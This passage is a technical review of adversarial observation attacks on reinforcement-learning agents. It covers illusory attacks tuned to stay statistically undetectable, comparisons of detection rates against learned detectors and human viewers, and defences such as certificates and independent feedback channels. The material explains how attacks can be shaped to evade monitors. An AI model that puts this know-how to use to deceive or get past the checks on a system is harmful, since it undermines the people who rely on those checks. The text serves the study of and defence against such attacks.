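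This average is over clean data, whereas the thermometer example averaged over altered readings. The two agree for a fixed shift in Gaussian noise but can differ otherwise. The clean version determines how quickly a defender can detect the attack by watching many independent runs. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the best test's chance of missing the attack eventually shrinks by a factor of about e^(−KL) per run. For example, if an attack leaves 90% of runs unchanged and the rest contain something impossible in clean data, the divergence is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and the chance that the defender has seen nothing impossible after k runs is 0.9ᵏ.

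If the divergence is zero, no test of the observations and actions can do better than guessing, however many runs the defender collects. Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack with zero divergence a perfect illusory attack. They also study attacks that keep the divergence below a small positive limit.

In systems where the current state and action determine the odds of the next state, a defender has three things to check: that every observation is a possible state, that it follows from the previous observation and action with the right probability, and that the earlier history makes no further difference. Even if the observations pass all three checks, the true state may be quite different from the one observed.

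Perfect illusory attacks aren't possible in every system. If a system always starts in the same state and changes without randomness, the victim's actions determine exactly what it should see, so any false observation is inconsistent with how the system works. The attacker needs some uncertainty to exploit, such as a variable starting state.

### Two states and a false report

Suppose an agent starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3, observes its state, and takes the action that suits that state, after which the episode ends. An attacker who always reports the wrong state makes every action wrong, but the agent then sees A two thirds of the time instead of one third.

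The attacker can avoid this by reporting B whenever the true state is A, and A in half of the cases where the true state is B. The agent then sees A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and B with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, both as before. But it acts correctly only when the state is B and the report is true, which happens a third of the time.

| What the attacker reports | How often the agent sees A | KL divergence | How often it acts correctly |
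|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1/3 | 0 | Always |
| B for A, and A for half of the Bs | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B for A, and A for three quarters of the Bs | 1/2 | 0.057 | 1/6 |
| Always the wrong state | 2/3 | 0.23 | Never |

Franzmeyer and colleagues give the agent's expected return (its average total reward) under the undetectable attack as 1/6. If every correct action earned 1 and every wrong one 0, the return would be 1/3. Under this attack the agent acts correctly only in state B, so a return of 1/6 requires a correct action there to earn 1/2. If a correct action in A earns 2, the return without an attack is 1.

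The paper's figure of about 0.11 for the KL divergence of the unrestricted attack is also hard to reproduce. Natural logarithms give (ln 2)/3 = 0.23, and logarithms to base 10 give 0.10. Anyone reusing a divergence limit from the paper should check its units.

A defender needs several episodes to detect even the crudest version of the attack, which always falsifies the observation. After 20 episodes under this version, the agent has seen A about 13 times, compared with about 7 without an attack. An alarm that sounds when the agent has seen A 11 or more times would catch it 91% of the time. The alarm would sound 3.8% of the time with no attack, and just as often under the undetectable version.

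The KL divergence does not depend on the Euclidean distance between observations. If the agent receives A and B as the numbers 0 and 1, every false report changes the observation by the full range. If it receives them as 0.500 and 0.501, every false report changes the observation by only 0.001, but the KL divergence is the same.

### When results give the attack away

The two-state attack is undetectable only if the agent never learns whether its actions were correct. The agent always acts correctly without an attack but fails in two out of three episodes under attack, so a single accurate report of failure would reveal the tampering.

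Russo and Proutiere consider this problem in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) for an attacker that changes the agent's actions instead of its observations. They point out that the victim can easily detect such an attack if it also sees rewards that depend on the action carried out. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead assume that the victim has no independent reward signal once it is in use. They argue that even where such a signal exists, rewards are often rare or late and give little information about the present state.

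That is plausible for many robots, but somebody else may see the results. In one of their demonstrations, on CartPole, the agent keeps seeing a balanced pole while the real one falls over. A person standing next to the cart would easily notice the attack, even though it doesn't show up in the agent's own record.

### How often detectors and people noticed

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested attacks on four simulated systems: CartPole; Pendulum, in which the agent holds a pendulum upright; and two running robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah. They gave the victim a detector that learned from clean runs how each system moves. The detector scored how unusual each step was and raised an alarm when a running total of the excess grew too large. They tuned the alarm to a false-alarm rate of 3% per episode.

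The table compares two learned attacks, one with only a norm limit and one that also limits the KL divergence. Both had the same norm budget of 0.2 on rescaled observations, so a looser distance limit doesn't explain the difference in detection.

| Task | Return, no attack | Return, norm limit only | Caught | Return, KL limit too | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 3.6% |
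| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 3.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | 96% | −261 | 1.6% |

The attack with the KL limit did about two thirds or more of the damage and almost never set off the alarm more often than clean runs did. Reducing the norm budget to 0.05 helped the norm-limited attacks only a little, since the detector still caught 76% to 100% of them. One of these, Kumar and colleagues' attack on CartPole, shows that a small perturbation can do little damage and still be easy to detect. It lowered the return only from 500 to 485, but the detector caught it 87% of the time.

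Perfect illusory attacks set off the alarm in about 3% of episodes, the same as in clean runs. They cut the return to 30 on CartPole and 6 on HalfCheetah, but only to 679 on Hopper.

These results are strong evidence about this detector but weaker evidence about detectors in general. Franzmeyer and colleagues set the KL limit for each task according to how sensitive the detector was, which gave the attacker an advantage that a real one might lack. The zero for HalfCheetah is also odd, because the detector flagged about 3% of clean episodes there, which would mean around 30 alarms in 1,000 episodes. The false runs seem to have been more ordinary than real ones, and a defender who also tested for this over many episodes might notice.

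The tasks were also simple, since an observation had at most 17 numbers and the attacker knew exactly how each system moved. Keeping up a false video of a busy street would be much harder.

Ten graduate-level students also watched short clips from Pendulum and CartPole. For each clip, they said whether the system was the same as the one in an introductory video.

| Clip | Share that participants marked as different |
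|---|---|
| No attack | 34% |
| Attack with a KL limit | 32% |
| Learned attack with a norm limit only | 81% |
| Kumar and colleagues' attack (CartPole only) | 83% |

People clearly noticed the norm-limited attacks, although they also suspected a third of the clean clips. Whether they missed the other attacks is less certain. The percentages correspond to 54 answers per kind of clip and task, so there were probably nine participants rather than ten. With so few answers, the participants could have been about ten percentage points better at spotting the KL-limited attack than the table shows. The CartPole clips also lasted only ten frames, so they are weak evidence of what someone would notice over several minutes.

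For the Pendulum clips, Franzmeyer and colleagues penalised the largest single deviation as well as the squared Euclidean distance. They don't explain why, but the squared distance alone may have allowed occasional jumps that a viewer would see.

### Six attacks with the same pixel limit

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a newer comparison in *CIVA* by attacking DreamerV3, an agent that acts on a running internal summary of what it has seen. Its observations are 64 by 64 colour camera images, so n = 12,288. Every attack could change each value by at most 24/255, which allows a Euclidean distance of up to 10.4. The table gives the results for a simulated robot that has to walk.

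| Attack | Reward lost | Frame-to-frame change, in grey levels | SSIM | Action KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 1.8% | 9.1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| UAP-RL | 23.3% | 0 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| PA-AD | 17.4% | 20.0 | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| Illusory (their version) | 16.5% | 11.0 | 0.45 | 1.02 |
| DAPGD | 18.8% | 12.3 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| CIVA | 26.1% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 1.13 |

The third column shows how much the perturbation of an average pixel value changes from one frame to the next, so a large value means the perturbation flickers. SSIM, the structural similarity score, is 1 for identical images. Action KL measures how much the attack changes the victim's choice of actions.

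An attack's results can't be predicted from the limit of 24/255. At that limit, the reward lost ranged from 2% to 26%, the flicker from none to 20 grey levels and the SSIM from 0.35 to 0.75. CIVA's SSIM also varied between tasks. It was 0.97 in Crafter, a survival game, but 0.57 in Pong, where four of the other five attacks scored higher.

Removing smoothing over time from CIVA left the damage on the walking task almost unchanged, at 26.8%, but raised its flicker from 0.65 to 1.75 grey levels.

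A perturbation that doesn't flicker can still be detected. UAP-RL adds the same pattern to every frame, which looks like a dirty lens. A viewer might get used to it, but a program could easily find it by averaging many frames, because the pattern stays fixed while the scene moves. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether people or detectors notice the pattern, so flicker and SSIM are only indirect measures of stealth. They consider 24/255 a good compromise between strength and visibility, but it is well above the level at which volunteers could usually pick out altered photographs of faces.

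Each reward figure is an average over only five episodes, so the gap between 23% and 26% could be chance. The attacks started at step 200 of 1,000, so if reward comes at a steady rate, CIVA reduced what the robot could still earn by about a third.

### What an observation should be close to

Wang and colleagues describe the illusory attack as adding a penalty on the distance, such as L2 or LPIPS (the learned perceptual distance), between the altered image and a predicted clean image. Unlike the usual penalty, which measures distance from the camera's actual image, this one measures distance from what the victim should expect to see. It also differs from the KL divergence of whole runs, which accounts for the probability of every possible observation.

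The last difference matters, for example, when a ball reaches a fork and rolls to −1 or +1 with equal probability. The average prediction is 0, where the ball never goes. A false reading of 0 is at distance 0 from that prediction, while both genuine readings are at distance 1. A KL divergence of the kind a defender needs would reveal that the false reading is impossible.

We may therefore learn little about the original attack from the version that Wang and colleagues tested. That version's frame-to-frame change of 11 grey levels would be surprising in an attack designed to keep observations consistent. The formula as printed would make the attack raise the value of the victim's actions instead of lowering it. The victim did lose reward, so this is probably a misprint.

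However, Franzmeyer and colleagues used a similar measure themselves for the four larger systems, where they found the exact divergence too hard to compute. They took the squared Euclidean distance between each false observation and the one that should have followed from the previous false observation and the victim's action, averaged over the last 50 steps. This is reasonable in a simulator with almost no randomness, where there is only one correct next observation. Squared distance can therefore be a good measure of consistency if it is measured from the observation that should have come next.

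The right place to measure closeness depends on who is checking. A person with a second camera can compare the observation with the true scene. The agent usually has only its own record, so it can compare the observation with a prediction. An engineer who reviews last month's data may only be able to compare a run with the others. Someone who never sees the observations can still compare the agent's behaviour with its normal behaviour.

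### Changes in the agent's actions

An action-based measure compares the victim's actions with and without the perturbation. The action KL in Wang and colleagues' comparison is the KL divergence between the two action distributions at each step, averaged over the attack. Pixel distance doesn't measure this difference, which matters because a perturbation that doesn't change the actions can't do any harm through them.

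A large change in an agent's action probabilities doesn't always do much harm. Suppose an agent picks one of two equally good routes at random, and an attack moves the odds from 50:50 to 95:5. The divergence is 0.83, but the agent loses nothing. An attack that lowers the chance of a car braking for a pedestrian from 99% to 50% is far more dangerous, yet its divergence is smaller, at 0.64. If the attack changes only that step in an 800-step episode, it adds just 0.0008 to the average divergence.

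The experiments show the same mismatch. In Crafter, DAPGD had an action KL of 1.96 and reduced the agent's reward by 10%, while CIVA had an action KL of 0.33 and reduced it by 30%. On the walking task, PA-AD had the largest action KL but ranked fourth by reward lost. MAD is designed to maximise action KL but had the smallest of the six attacks on that task, so a low value can also mean that the search for a perturbation failed.

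Another problem with action KL as a measure of stealth is that computing it requires the original observation, which an outside observer doesn't have. The observer sees only the actions and has to decide whether they fit the situation. Franzmeyer and colleagues mention earlier detectors that work this way. One predicts the current frame and checks whether the victim's actions match the prediction, and another looks for sequences of actions that the agent would be unlikely to produce.

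### Attacks that leave reward within reach

A small distance limit can still allow an attack that hides what the agent needs to see, such as the ball in Pong. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) address this by limiting an attack both by its L2 size and by how much reward an agent adapted to it could still get.

Their definition uses the best return available without an attack and the best return available under the worst attack within the distance limit. An attack preserves a share α if the best adapted policy can still get at least

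worst-case return + α × (clean return − worst-case return)

from every state and action. If the clean return is 100, the worst-case return is 20 and α is 0.6, at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 must remain within reach.

Schott and colleagues use the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, the agent will still recover if an attacker hides almost everything from it for a while, but on the bridge the same perturbation makes it fall. The agent should learn to avoid the bridge if there is another route. Otherwise, the attack has to be weaker there, or the agent can learn only that the task is impossible. A single distance limit for all states is therefore too strict in some states or too loose in others.

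This measure and Euclidean distance can rank attacks in opposite orders. If an attacker reverses the sign of every reading throughout the episode, the distance may be enormous, but an agent that knows about the reversal can undo it and lose nothing. Erasing the four pixels that show a ball changes the observation by only a small distance, yet the agent cannot recover the ball by adapting.

Schott and colleagues tested the idea on HalfCheetah, using a learned estimate to set the L2 size of the perturbation at every step, normally up to 0.3. Against a fixed victim, a smaller α led to larger perturbations and lower returns, as intended. They then trained agents against these attacks. Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 performed well at many attack sizes, and 0.6 gave the best results. Agents trained at one fixed size performed well only against attacks of about that size. Agents trained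 on random sizes did better, but still scored lower than the one trained with α = 0.6.

The evidence comes from one simulated robot and three training runs per setting. The true definition requires the best possible adapted policy, which nobody has for a system like this, so the method uses a slowly updated copy of the agent in training instead. The resulting estimates can be wrong, in which case an attack may leave less achievable reward than α is meant to guarantee.

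A reward-preserving attack is not necessarily stealthy either. The definition concerns what an adapted agent could achieve, so the actual victim may still fail badly and visibly. The definition is mainly useful for making a test or training method fair, because it distinguishes a policy that copes poorly from a task that has become impossible.

### Certificates and detectors

A good argument for norm limits is that they make proofs possible. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee for agents covers every perturbation within its budget, whether or not any test could detect it. It therefore covers illusory attacks that stay within the budget, including perfect ones, which a detector that sees only the victim's record cannot detect.

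A limit on the KL divergence is a poor basis for such guarantees. In the two-state example, an attacker can report A and B at random in the usual proportions, which keeps the divergence at zero and removes all information about the true state. The agent's best response is to ignore the reports and always act as if the state were B, which is right two thirds of the time, and no policy can guarantee more. A limit on distance can do better because the false observation may still have to contain some of the information in the true one.

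Norm-based defences protect less well at larger distances. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested two of them at budgets of 0.05 and 0.2. Adding random noise to the observations, the method behind Kumar and colleagues' guarantee, improved the victim's performance under attack by 61% on average at the smaller budget and 15% at the larger one. Training against a learned attacker improved it by 10% and 8%, respectively.

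Detectors fill part of the gap, because large perturbations that ignore the laws of motion are easy to catch. But they only help if the agent can do something useful after an alarm, such as stopping or calling a person. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that it can, and acknowledge that this won't always be true. A false-alarm rate of 3% per episode may also be too high in practice, since a warehouse robot that completes 200 deliveries a day would stop needlessly about six times.

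Neither method handles a large false observation that fits everything else the agent sees. For that, Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend "reality feedback channels", sources of information that the attacker can't alter. Such a channel needn't be very accurate. If the agent in the two-state example had a second sensor that identified the true state 90% of the time, the sensor would agree with the observation in 90% of episodes without an attack, and in 37% under the otherwise undetectable attack. An alarm that sounds when the two agree in six or fewer of ten episodes would catch the attack 97% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.3%.
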